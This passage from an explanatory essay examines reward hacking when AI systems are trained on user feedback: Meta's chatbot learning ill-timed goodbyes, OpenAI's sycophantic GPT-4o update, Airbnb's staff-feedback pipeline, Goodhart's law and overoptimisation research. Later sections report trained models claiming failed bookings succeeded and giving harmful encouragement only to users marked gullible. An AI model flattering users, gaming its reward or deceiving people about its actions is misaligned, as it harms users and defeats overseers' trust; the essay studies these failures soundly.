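| | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Reported 95% interval | – | +0.7% to +18.7% | +18.7% to +37.4% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
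| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

This is a much better test than Cursor's published one, because the assignment was random and Han and colleagues give their sample size and method. But their intervals are probably too narrow, because they treated every prompt as an independent trial when Meta had randomised users, and one user can leave many hearts. If reactions always came in pairs from the same person, for example, the variance would double. The p-value for the 9.7% rise would then go from 0.03 to about 0.13, though the 28% rise would still be far too large to put down to chance. An increase of just 17% in the variance would take the p-value for the smaller rise past the usual limit of 0.05.

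Both percentages also describe changes to a very small number: a 28% increase means 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The remaining users may have liked the new tone, disliked it or not noticed it. Han and colleagues don't report whether more of them came back, although the signal was chosen partly for its link with retention.

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16% in the versions that earned extra hearts. These percentages are hard to interpret because the score comes from a Bradley–Terry model, in which only the gaps between scores are meaningful. If the reward model is accurate and the gap was similar across prompts, a fall of 0.25 points means that annotators would prefer the original version's answer to the most heavily trained version's about 56% of the time. For the version with a weight of 0.1, the figure is about 52%. No human raters took part in this comparison,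 so these are predictions from a model that may have errors.

The chatbot's clearest fault was saying goodbye at the wrong time. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because people leave hearts when a pleasant conversation ends. The chatbot therefore learned to say goodbye. When one user typed gibberish, the version with the highest Love weight replied with a farewell, and did so again after each further message. In another example, the reward model gave a high score to a reply that answered a user's greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat.

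Han and colleagues found visible reward hacking only in the most heavily trained version, but the version with a weight of 0.1 had the same tendency. It said "bye" almost three times as often as the original. Both retrained versions ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the original, which matters when a user has just said they are unhappy and the chatbot could ask what is wrong. Han and colleagues considered the weight of 0.1 a healthy balance, though it limits the reward hacking without removing its cause. For future work, they suggest counting Love only for replies that already score well on helpfulness.

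Meta could predict the gain using the Love reward model. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in Love reactions in live tests. Han and colleagues recommend checking this score before release, alongside separate checks on facts, safety and helpfulness. But Meta had not trained any of those ten versions to raise the score, so the correlation is a less reliable guide to versions trained to do so. For the two retrained versions, the score rose by 18% and 33%, and Love reactions rose too, as predicted. The score did not reveal the problem with the goodbyes, which raised both it and the number of Love reactions.

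### The GPT-4o update in ChatGPT

OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, with a far larger audience. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company makes such updates by testing many small changes to the training separately and then combining them in one model. Reinforcement learning uses several rewards, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, along with changes to memory and fresher data.

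OpenAI's "early assessment" is that each change had looked beneficial by itself but "may have played a part in tipping the scales" when combined. The company believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback likely amplified the shift. It has also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so broadly. OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs reward, so the size of that reward's effect is unknown.

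Adding a reward can reverse an agent's decision even if the existing rewards stay the same, as these invented figures for the refund agent show. If the company audits every decision and adds a bonus of 1 to expected approval when the decision is correct, refusing an undeserving customer earns 1.2 and granting the refund earns 0.9, so the agent learns to refuse. If the company then adds a second approval reward of the same size as the first, refusing earns 1.4 and granting earns 1.8, so the agent learns to grant the refund even though the bonus for correctness has not changed.

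Before release, OpenAI tested the new model on mathematics, coding, chat and safety, and most of the results looked good. It also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the model. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems and had published principles against sycophancy in its models.

Some of OpenAI's own expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company's numbers were favourable, though, and it released the model because the users who had tried it responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

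The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives more detail, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Of OpenAI's many candidate versions, the one known internally as HH did best in the A/B test. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH prolonged conversations and praised the user too readily.

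The two accounts differ over how specific the warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, people with relevant experience objected, and OpenAI followed the test results instead.

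OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. Users soon complained, and by Sunday the company had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the model's instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The older version had problems too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had by then written that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI describes GG's responses as more balanced, which can be true even if GG was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe grave harm to some users that spring and summer, but this is poor evidence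 about the thumbs reward in particular, because HH was in use for only a few days.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as sycophancy, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B test results were good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy to its release process, let volunteers try some models earlier, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

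An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. Doing so may reduce flattery that people tire of. But HH had reportedly done well on daily returns, which already reflect a longer period than a thumbs-up does. Later events also suggest that users and the company may keep wanting different things. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, outside experts found the new model safer, but some users complained that it was colder. By October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT was telling employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users.

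### Airbnb's support tool

Airbnb took its feedback from employees instead of customers. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reads a customer's message, finds relevant documents and drafts two replies for a member of the support staff, who decides what to send. Because the staff know the company's rules and can see the whole case, their feedback is closer to an audit than to a customer rating.

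They annotated cases in four ways as they worked:

- They chose the better of the two drafts and said how much better it was.
- They recorded whether they had used the draft, and why.
- They marked which of the documents behind the draft were relevant.
- They named any policy or other information that the system had missed.

Each of these typically took one to two minutes. Human reviewers and a language model then looked for contradictions, such as a person who called a policy irrelevant but relied on it in the reply. Airbnb used the choices and the record of use to train the model that writes drafts, and used the document labels to train the models that find and rank sources. It didn't need a separate reward model because its training method, ORPO, learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers. An update took weeks with the new process, down from three months with the old one, in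 which people labelled past cases in spreadsheets.

The pilot was small, with 40 staff annotating more than 5,000 cases. They served customers in the United States through a messaging service that allowed them hours to reply. At about 11 cases each per day, this is less than three weeks of work. Zhao and colleagues say that these staff remained about as productive as those who didn't annotate. They describe no random assignment of staff or customers to the old and new systems, so a change in how often staff used the drafts could have other causes.

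Airbnb trained its models on the earlier 90% of the data and tested them on the latest 10%:

| Measure | Original system | Trained on old-style labels | Trained on live annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found among the top 75 | 63.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| Relevant documents among the top 8 | 35.7% | 39.4% | 41.0% |
| Helpfulness score | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Agreement with staff on sources | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
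| Replies judged correct | 85.1% | 86.8% | 88.2% |

Zhao and colleagues' headline gains, such as 11.7% for finding documents and 8.4% for helpfulness, compare the last column with the original system. The middle column is a better baseline for judging the live annotations themselves, since any recent training might have helped. Results in the last column are better than those in the middle one on every measure, but only modestly. For correct replies, the difference is 1.4 percentage points, with no error range given. The test cases also came from the live process, so they probably resembled the live training data more closely than they resembled the old-style labels.

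The helpfulness score came from two models, one that Airbnb had trained on its experts' preferences and GPT-4, which answered seven questions about each reply. Each agreed with the experts about 80% of the time. In a comparison that supports the result, people preferred the retrained system's reply in 60% of cases and the original's in 33%. The rate at which staff used the drafts rose by 4.5%, though Zhao and colleagues don't give the starting rate.

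A smaller experiment in the same paper tested which feedback to train on. When Airbnb trained a model on drafts that staff had clearly preferred, its helpfulness score rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but its agreement with staff on which sources to cite fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When Airbnb kept only preferred drafts that staff had also used, helpfulness rose less, to 0.718, but agreement on sources improved to 0.137. So even trained employees, when asked only which reply they liked better, rewarded something other than sound sources. Using a draft is a stricter test, perhaps because the person who sends it must deal with the customer if it is wrong.

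Timing mattered for one of the four annotations, the staff's reports of missing information. In an experiment with about 2,000 cases, reviewers agreed with these reports 76.5% of the time when staff made them during the case, and 63.9% when they made them afterwards. Delay made almost no difference to the other three. A busy company could therefore let staff reply to the customer first and fill in most of the form later.

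Zhao and colleagues report no reward hack, but the conditions made one less likely. A person read every draft before a customer saw it, and the pilot was too short for repeated updates to build on each other's errors. Zhao and colleagues warn that staff may tire of annotating and that nobody knows how the quality would hold over a longer period or with a larger group. A refund company could copy the design by having staff decide some requests with the agent's draft in front of them. The agent would handle the rest alone, and if those were easier or different in kind, the staff's corrections might not apply to them.

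### What each company measured

| System | Signal used in training | Published results | Independent check of decision quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer (coding agent) | Users' responses, including what happened to edits | Edits kept, dissatisfied messages, latency | None published. Cursor ran its own benchmark before each release but gave no results for these updates |
| Meta AI (chatbot) | Love reactions, with rewards for helpfulness and safety | Love reactions, model-scored helpfulness, safety violations, goodbyes | Partial. Safety tests and a helpfulness model trained on annotators' choices, but no published check of facts |
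| ChatGPT (chatbot) | Thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, added to existing rewards | No figures, only a statement that most tests and the A/B results looked good | Partial. Tests of ability and safety, none for sycophancy, and expert doubts that OpenAI overruled |
| Airbnb (drafts for support staff) | Staff's preferences, use of drafts, document labels and reports of missing information | Documents found, helpfulness, sources, correctness, use of drafts | Closest to one. Staff reviewed replies for accuracy and compliance with policy, but Airbnb didn't report what happened to customers |

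## Why a rising score can mean worse decisions

Suppose the refund company trains its agent on thumbs-ups, and training turns refusals into grants one at a time, starting with the customers who most deserve a refund. As in the earlier invented figures, 6,000 of every 10,000 requests deserve a refund, and customers give a thumbs-up to 90% of grants and 20% of refusals.

| Refusals turned into grants | Approval | Correct decisions |
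|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.9% | 85% |
| 900 | 66.2% | 94% |
| 1,800 | 72.5% | 85% |
| 4,300 (all of them) | 90% | 60% |

The first 900 changes correct all of the agent's wrong refusals. After that, the only customers still refused are those who should be, so every further grant is a mistake, and by 1,800 changes the agent is right no more often than at the start. Approval rises at the same rate throughout, so a chart of it wouldn't show when the decisions started getting worse.

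It is generous to assume that training starts with the most deserving customers, because every new grant raises the ratings equally. If training picked refusals to reverse at random, only about one in five would involve a deserving customer. After 900 changes, approval would again be 66.2%, but the agent would decide correctly about 80% of the time instead of 94%.

### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

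The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

Regressional Goodhart is a matter of luck. Some of the agent's best-rated decisions were good, and others went to customers who were in a good mood. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* includes a formula for the simplest case, in which the proxy equals the target plus independent noise and both follow a normal distribution. The share of a gain in the proxy that is real is then

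variance of the target ÷ (variance of the target + variance of the noise)

When the result and the error in the score have equal variances, half of the gain in score is real, and a higher score still goes with a better result on average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that this relationship depends heavily on how the errors are distributed. If huge errors are more common than huge successes, a higher score goes with a worse result among the very highest scores.

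In extremal Goodhart, the proxy was accurate over the range where people had observed it, but optimisation moves the system out of that range. In the example in the table above, the current agent refuses too many deserving customers, so for a while granting more refunds also makes its decisions more accurate.

Causal Goodhart arises when acting on the system changes the relationship that made the proxy useful. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills, and builds so many that they alter the wind. They also count direct manipulation of the measure as causal Goodhart. A refund agent that asked every satisfied customer to click the thumbs-up would raise its approval score without changing its decisions.

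In adversarial Goodhart, other people exploit the measure for their own aims. In the standard story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. Similarly, customers who discover that writing "arrived broken" gets them a refund will write it. Collecting more ratings would average out customers' moods, but it wouldn't help with customers who have learned what to write.

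### The curves of 2022

Researchers had often seen a reward model's score rise while quality fell, but human labels were too expensive for anyone to measure the effect carefully. Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used most of those labels to train smaller proxy models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then raised the proxy's score in two ways, reinforcement learning and best-of-*n* sampling, and measured how the gold score changed. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest.

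They measured how far each method had moved the policy from its starting point by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence. The gain in the gold score fitted these formulas:

- best-of-*n*: *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β ln *d*)

Here α describes how quickly the true score rises at first, and β how strongly the proxy's faults lower it later. Both are fitted to the data separately for each method. For best-of-*n*, the true score peaks where the slope is zero, at *d* = α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance.

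The team proposed the best-of-*n* formula from data with *n* up to 1,000, and it still held when they extended the experiment to 60,000. The other formula is less certain because it implies an infinitely steep rise at the start, and the team doubts that it holds there.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training but peaked at almost the same distance, although the team tried only two sizes. The team attributes the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, because normally distributed noise alone would slow the gold score's rise but not reverse it.

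### What later work confirmed and corrected

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that, like Airbnb's, learn directly from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, but so did a simple quadratic in *d*, so the evidence for the general shape is stronger than the evidence for the logarithm. Making an answer longer is a well-known way to raise a judge's rating without improving the answer, but correcting for length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

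Written rubrics have the same weakness. In a medical experiment, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracked a model's score under its training rubric and under a separate gold measure. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The gold score then fell modestly, to an average of 28.2% over the last 200 steps, while the training rubric score kept rising to 72%. In a science experiment, the gold score fell further, by 22 points from its peak.

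But a flawed proxy doesn't have to produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis that found steady improvement, immediate decline, or decline followed by recovery, depending on the conditions. If a proxy overrates every answer by the same amount, its error does no harm because the ranking stays correct. The harm depends on whether the errors favour the behaviour that training selects. They do in the refund example, and the random-order version of the calculation shows immediate decline.

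The unhackable proxies described earlier are too rare to be very useful in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition on how people actually choose proxies. A reward is a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation, *r*, with the true reward under some base policy, such as the agent before training. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy does worse on the true reward than the base policy did. For the refund agent, predicted approval qualifies as a correlated proxy for correctness, because *r* is about 0.14. It is also hackable, because the agent that maximises it is right 60% of the time, while the current agent is right 85% of the time.

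Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty for moving away from the base policy can guarantee that true performance doesn't fall, as long as the proxy gain exceeds the penalty. The required penalty weight is proportional to √(1 − *r*²), where *r* is the correlation between the proxy and true performance. This factor is 0.44 at a correlation of 0.9 and 0.99 at a correlation of 0.14, so the weaker proxy needs more than twice the penalty weight.

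Based on their theorem, Laidlaw and colleagues also replace the standard KL penalty, which compares the probabilities of individual actions. Their penalty compares how often the two policies end up in each situation and take each action there, using chi-squared divergence, which penalises very unusual behaviour more heavily. The difference matters when small changes add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy counted the cost of insulin. A policy could give slightly less insulin at every step, barely changing any single action, and the patient's blood sugar would still drift far outside the healthy range.

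The scores in that simulation were as follows (in thousands, where closer to zero is better):

| Training | True score |
|---|---|
| None (base policy) | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −599.0 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −73.4 |
| Proxy, chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | −47.6 |
| True reward | −43.4 |

This is a reason for caution in applying the chatbot penalty to an agent. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one reply, because it faces no later situations. If an agent becomes slightly less likely to open the delivery record, the situations it faces afterward can change. However, none of the multi-step tests involved a language model, and each figure is for the penalty strength that worked best on the true reward. An operator would need audits to find that strength.

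### How much feedback supports how much training

Gao and colleagues found no tidy law for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If *M* is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and *K* is the KL divergence the policy may use up, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of *K* and ln *M*)

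As long as *K* is below about ln *M*, further training can help. Beyond that point, the comparisons don't contain enough information to support it, and further training may exploit the reward model's errors. Doubling the number of comparisons raises ln *M* by only 0.7. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range the team tested, raises √ln *M* by about 40%.

In the tests, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled the pairs, and proxies with up to 4 billion parameters learned from those labels. The formula explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in peak gold scores. For the smallest proxy, plain ln *M* fit about equally well, so support for the square root comes mostly from the theory and the larger proxies. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy.

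A more serious limit for the refund company is that the labels in these experiments, as in those of 2022, came from the same model that defined the true score. The proxy went wrong only because it had learned imperfectly from those labels. In the refund example, even a reward model that predicted approval perfectly would mislead the agent, so collecting more ratings wouldn't solve the problem.

### What the usual remedies can do

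A KL penalty limits the damage by limiting the change. If the penalty has weight *w*, the best response to the approval reward is to multiply the agent's odds of granting each request by e^(0.7/*w*), where 0.7 is the difference in approval between a grant and a refusal. Suppose the current agent grants each deserving request with a probability of 85% and each undeserving one with a probability of 15%:

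| Penalty weight | Approval | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 59.9% | 85.0% |
| 2 | 63.0% | 85.4% |
| 1 | 66.0% | 84.7% |
| 0.5 | 71.9% | 80.8% |
| 0.1 | 89.8% | 60.2% |

The agent stays near its starting point under a strong penalty and grants nearly everything under a weak one. No penalty weight raises the share of correct decisions by even half a percentage point, because the penalty slows good and bad changes alike. The company cannot tell from the approval column which row to choose.

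An ensemble uses several reward models and takes their average score, or the lowest. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) argued for this approach. If one model has a quirk that the others lack, the policy gains less by exploiting it, especially when the lowest score counts. But five reward models trained on the same customers' ratings would share the fault of scoring an undeserved grant above a correct refusal.

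Capping the reward stops an agent from pursuing extreme scores. This should help when the proxy's errors are rare but enormous, but it does little when they are ordinary. If the reward for each refund decision were capped at 0.5, a grant would earn 0.5 and a refusal 0.2, so the agent would still learn to grant. Only a cap at or below 0.2 would remove that preference, and both decisions would then earn the same reward, so the agent couldn't learn from it which was better. The company could instead stop rewarding approval once it reached 66.2% overall, but it would need audits to find that number, which would change with the mix of requests.

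Early stopping has the same requirement. Developers can choose when to stop by splitting the feedback in half and fitting a separate reward model to each half. They train the policy on one reward model and stop when its score on the other no longer improves. Lambert describes an experiment from 2022 in which the two scores diverged after about 150,000 training samples. This method catches a policy that exploits the quirks of one reward model, but it can miss one that pleases customers with bad decisions, because both halves contain the same customers' preferences. In the refund example, the company has to audit decisions to find the point where they start getting worse, and a small audit finds it late. With 400 audited decisions before an update and 400 after, a fall in accuracy from 94% to 90% would only just be statistically significant. By then the agent would be granting about 400 more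 undeserved refunds every week.

### Repeated rounds of feedback

All of these remedies keep the reward model fixed. A live system can instead collect new user ratings of the agent's current behavior and refit the reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that if training covers the same total distance in *k* rounds, with new feedback before each, the final gold score will be β*d* ln *k* higher than with one round. The second round adds 0.69 times β*d*, the third 0.41 and the fourth 0.29. The prediction assumes that every new reward model is as accurate near the current policy as the first one was near the starting policy.

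In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on a small language model with 410 million parameters. The proxy reward models had 70 million and 160 million parameters, and a gold model with 7 billion took the place of human raters. In each round, the gold model compared answers that the current policy gave to 1,000 instructions. The researchers varied which feedback the new reward model learned from, whether they combined that model with earlier reward models, and where the policy started the next round.

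Fresh feedback brought the reward model's scores closer to the gold scores with each round, especially when the team pooled the feedback from every round instead of using only the latest. After one round, a policy that moved far enough from its starting point ended with a negative gold score. After four rounds of pooling the feedback and restarting the policy each time, the gold score stayed positive at the same distance. The gains flattened after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained under every design. Averaging old and new reward models did no better than using the newest alone, although averaging worked better when the proxy reward models were larger.

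The policy was harder to repair. Results improved with each round when training restarted from the original model. When each round instead began with the policy from the previous one, the policy over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, even though its reward model was learning from fresh feedback. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, meaning the policy produced such a narrow range of answers that training had few alternatives to reinforce. Starting from a blend of old and new weights worked better on average but did not fix the worst runs.

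A company that keeps updating its live agent in effect starts each update from the previous policy. Its updates may be far smaller than the 6,000 training steps in each of these rounds, so the agent may never change enough to get stuck. It would still be prudent to keep the original model and all the feedback, and to retrain from the beginning now and then. Retraining takes computing time and loses whatever the agent learned that the stored feedback doesn't contain.

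Other researchers have tried to update the reward model without waiting for a new round. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal activations behind each answer, because they looked different in answers that exploited the reward. This might catch an exploit earlier, but it can't provide the reward model with evidence of whether a kettle was broken.

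### How the loop shapes its own evidence

Unlike customers, the simulated raters in these experiments would compare anything the team showed them, never changed their minds, and never went elsewhere.

An agent gets feedback only on what it does. The current refund agent refuses 4,300 requests a week, so if 2% of customers leave a rating, the company receives 86 ratings of refusals. An agent that had learned to grant 9,800 requests would refuse only 200, and the company would receive four such ratings. If the company then suspected that refusals had been better decisions than their ratings suggested, it would have almost no feedback on refusals to learn from. Recommender systems have the same problem, because users can't click on items the system has stopped showing.

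Customers also adapt. Researchers use the term "performative prediction" for cases in which deploying a model changes the data that it will later meet. Suppose, with more invented figures, that each undeserved refund beyond the current 600 a week brings in one extra undeserving request the following week, because people tell their friends. If the agent grants a share *u* of such requests, their weekly number *N* settles where *N* = 4,000 + (*uN* − 600), which gives

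*N* = 3,400 ÷ (1 − *u*)

If the agent grants 15% of them, as it does now, this comes to the familiar 4,000. If it grants half, the number rises to 6,800. If it grants them all, the number keeps growing by 3,400 every week.

A test on last month's requests would miss this. On the old mix of customers, an agent that grants every deserving request and half of the others would have 76% approval and be right 80% of the time. Once the new customers arrive, its approval is 71% and it is right 73% of the time. If the company responds to the shortfall in approval by training harder on approval, the agent will grant more refunds and attract more undeserving requests.

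Theorists call a model stable if retraining it on the data its own use produces would leave it unchanged. Repeated retraining tends to produce a stable model when people react only mildly to each new version, but it may oscillate or diverge when they react strongly. But stability is not evidence that a model makes good decisions. An agent that grants every request is stable when trained on approval ratings, because granting a request earns a higher rating than refusing it, whoever the user is.

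Even an honest audit may also be misleading if customers leave. Suppose that 1,000 of the deserving requests each week come from buyers of fragile goods, and that the agent wrongly refuses 600 of them. If these customers leave, the company has 9,000 requests and 5,300 grants. Approval rises from 59.9% to 61.2%, and the share of correct decisions from 85% to 90%, because the agent has driven away the customers it treated worst, without any change in how it makes decisions.

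This kind of drift can happen even when no single update looks wrong. To notice it, the company has to track who is making claims as well as how the agent decides them. It can do this by measuring the number of claims per order, the mix of goods, and how many refused customers buy again.

### When new feedback corrects the proxy

As with the reward hacks at Cursor, repeated feedback corrects a fault only if the people giving it notice the fault and dislike it. If a reward model overrates long replies, the agent will write longer ones, customers will tire of them and rate them lower, and the next reward model will learn to score them lower. Wolf and colleagues defined quality as their raters' judgement, so the raters always noticed faults.

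The loop entrenches a fault that its raters can't see or that benefits them. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that evaluators and policies trained in turn often settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them. They give no measured rate, but the refund example shows how this can happen. Customers would rate refunds highly in every new batch of ratings, and the better the reward model fitted those ratings, the more reliably the agent would grant undeserved refunds.

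Correction also depends on the agent still trying alternatives often enough for someone to judge them, and on the company being able to return to a policy that hasn't narrowed too far. Neither would be enough for the refund agent while customers' approval decides the reward. The company needs someone who gains nothing from the refund to judge each sampled decision, and the sample has to include refusals even after the agent has almost stopped making them. The company also needs to follow up with customers who no longer appear in its data, since an audit of current requests would miss them.

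## When people reward what looks right

A reviewer acting in good faith, with nothing to gain from a refund, can still approve a bad decision. Raters usually judge an answer before its consequences arrive. Checking it takes time they may not have, so they go by how confident or well organised it looks. Most people also like answers that agree with them. Training on these ratings rewards an agent for answers that look right, and it may learn to produce those more easily than correct ones.

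### Ratings given before the result

Someone who rates shopping advice at the end of a chat is rating how well they expect the product to suit them. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when a chatbot can influence that expectation. In its simulated shop, a purchase scores −1 if the product lacks a feature the customer needs. For a suitable product, the score is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so the cheapest one scores 1. Buying nothing scores 0.

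Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, but none on offer has it. If the chatbot claims that the cheapest one does, and the customer is 90% sure this is true, buying it has an expected score of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. An honest answer leads to no purchase and a score of 0, so the lie gets a higher rating when ratings are based on expectations. Once the television arrives, the lie's actual score is −1, which is lower than the honest answer's 0.

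Liang and colleagues therefore collected ratings only after raters had seen the outcome. To avoid waiting for real purchases, they had a language model simulate what the customer would buy and how it would turn out. The simulation may contain errors, but the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by exaggerating, as long as the simulator doesn't rely on the chatbot's claims.

The researchers trained small Llama models on comparisons made by a larger model that played the customer. In the main shopping experiment, when the simulated customer rated conversations immediately, its satisfaction rose during training while the true score of its purchases fell below zero. When it rated them after the simulated outcome, both satisfaction and the true score rose.

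Liang and colleagues then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people recruited online. Each person had a requirement, asked a chatbot about products whose features they couldn't see, and decided whether to buy. Everyone rated the chatbot, then rated it again after the buyers learned whether their product met the requirement.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
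|---|---|---|
| Rating at the end of the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (buyers who chose to return the product) | 64% | 23% |

At the end of the chat, people rated the two chatbots about equally, so a company comparing them on those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second, even though it was much better.

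Nobody in this study spent real money, and buyers learned for certain whether the product was suitable, which is seldom so clear in real life. People who didn't buy got no new information, so a chatbot that talked someone out of a good purchase would not get a lower second rating for it.

Collecting ratings later would catch some of the refund agent's lies. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the payment system fails for 300 of the refunds the agent grants in a week. Of these customers, 270 give a thumbs-up if the agent says the money is on its way, but only 120 do if it admits the failure and passes the case to staff. Ten days later, 15 might give a thumbs-up if the agent had lied, and 180 if it had told the truth. The delay wouldn't change the ratings from the 600 customers who received refunds they didn't deserve, because they would still have the money.

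Delayed ratings are also harder to collect and learn from. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* that companies rarely observe what happens after a conversation, and that training tends to follow whatever signal is plentiful and quick. They discuss personal advice, where outcomes may take months. A company that handles refunds could collect delayed ratings more easily, by asking customers again once the payment should have arrived.

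### Lies to the users who reward them

An agent can also exploit what its users can't see. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model talked to these users, and the researchers updated it before the next round, using the best- and worst-rated conversations as good and bad examples.

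In one of the four settings, an agent booked tickets and restaurant tables with a tool that returned an error. The user couldn't see the error message, which included an instruction not to give false information. Users tended to rate the agent badly when it mentioned the problem. After training, the agent often claimed that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead tried to talk the user out of the booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. At other times it acted as if it had never tried to book.

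In another setting, people discussed personal problems with a chatbot that had notes on their character. Only 2% of these users would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise them and behaved well with almost everyone else. Williams and colleagues give the example of a chef who had shouted at his staff and snapped at his wife. The chatbot suggested exploring the causes of his anger when the notes described him as independent, but when they described him as gullible, it blamed his staff and family and told him to assert his dominance.

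If 2% of the refund company's requests, or 200 a week, came from customers whom the agent could exploit in this way, mishandling all of them would lower the agent's share of correct decisions by at most two percentage points. A random audit of 400 decisions would include about eight of these requests. The company would be more likely to find the problem by checking whether the agent treats similar requests differently depending on the customer.

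Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. The first was to add examples from standard safety datasets to the training data. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the personal-problems setting, even when they made up 75% of the data. But it improved the chatbot's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, making it look safer than it was. When only 2% of users were exploitable, those tests showed no difference from the original model.

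The second safeguard was a critic, another language model (GPT-4o-mini) that read the conversations and removed harmful ones from the training data. The researchers varied its instructions and tried using the rejected conversations as bad examples. The critic often reduced the harm, though no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, the agent stopped lying about success and learned to talk users out of booking, which the critic was worse at recognising. In the personal-problems setting, the critic removed much of the harmful material, but the chatbot still learned to be harmful from the borderline cases that remained.

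Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected trouble and wrote the instructions for the simulated users, so their results don't show how often real users reward such behaviour. They also used a small model. But the experiments show that a model can learn through ordinary training on ratings to find a weakness that few users have, without being told to look for it.

### Raters who miss the error

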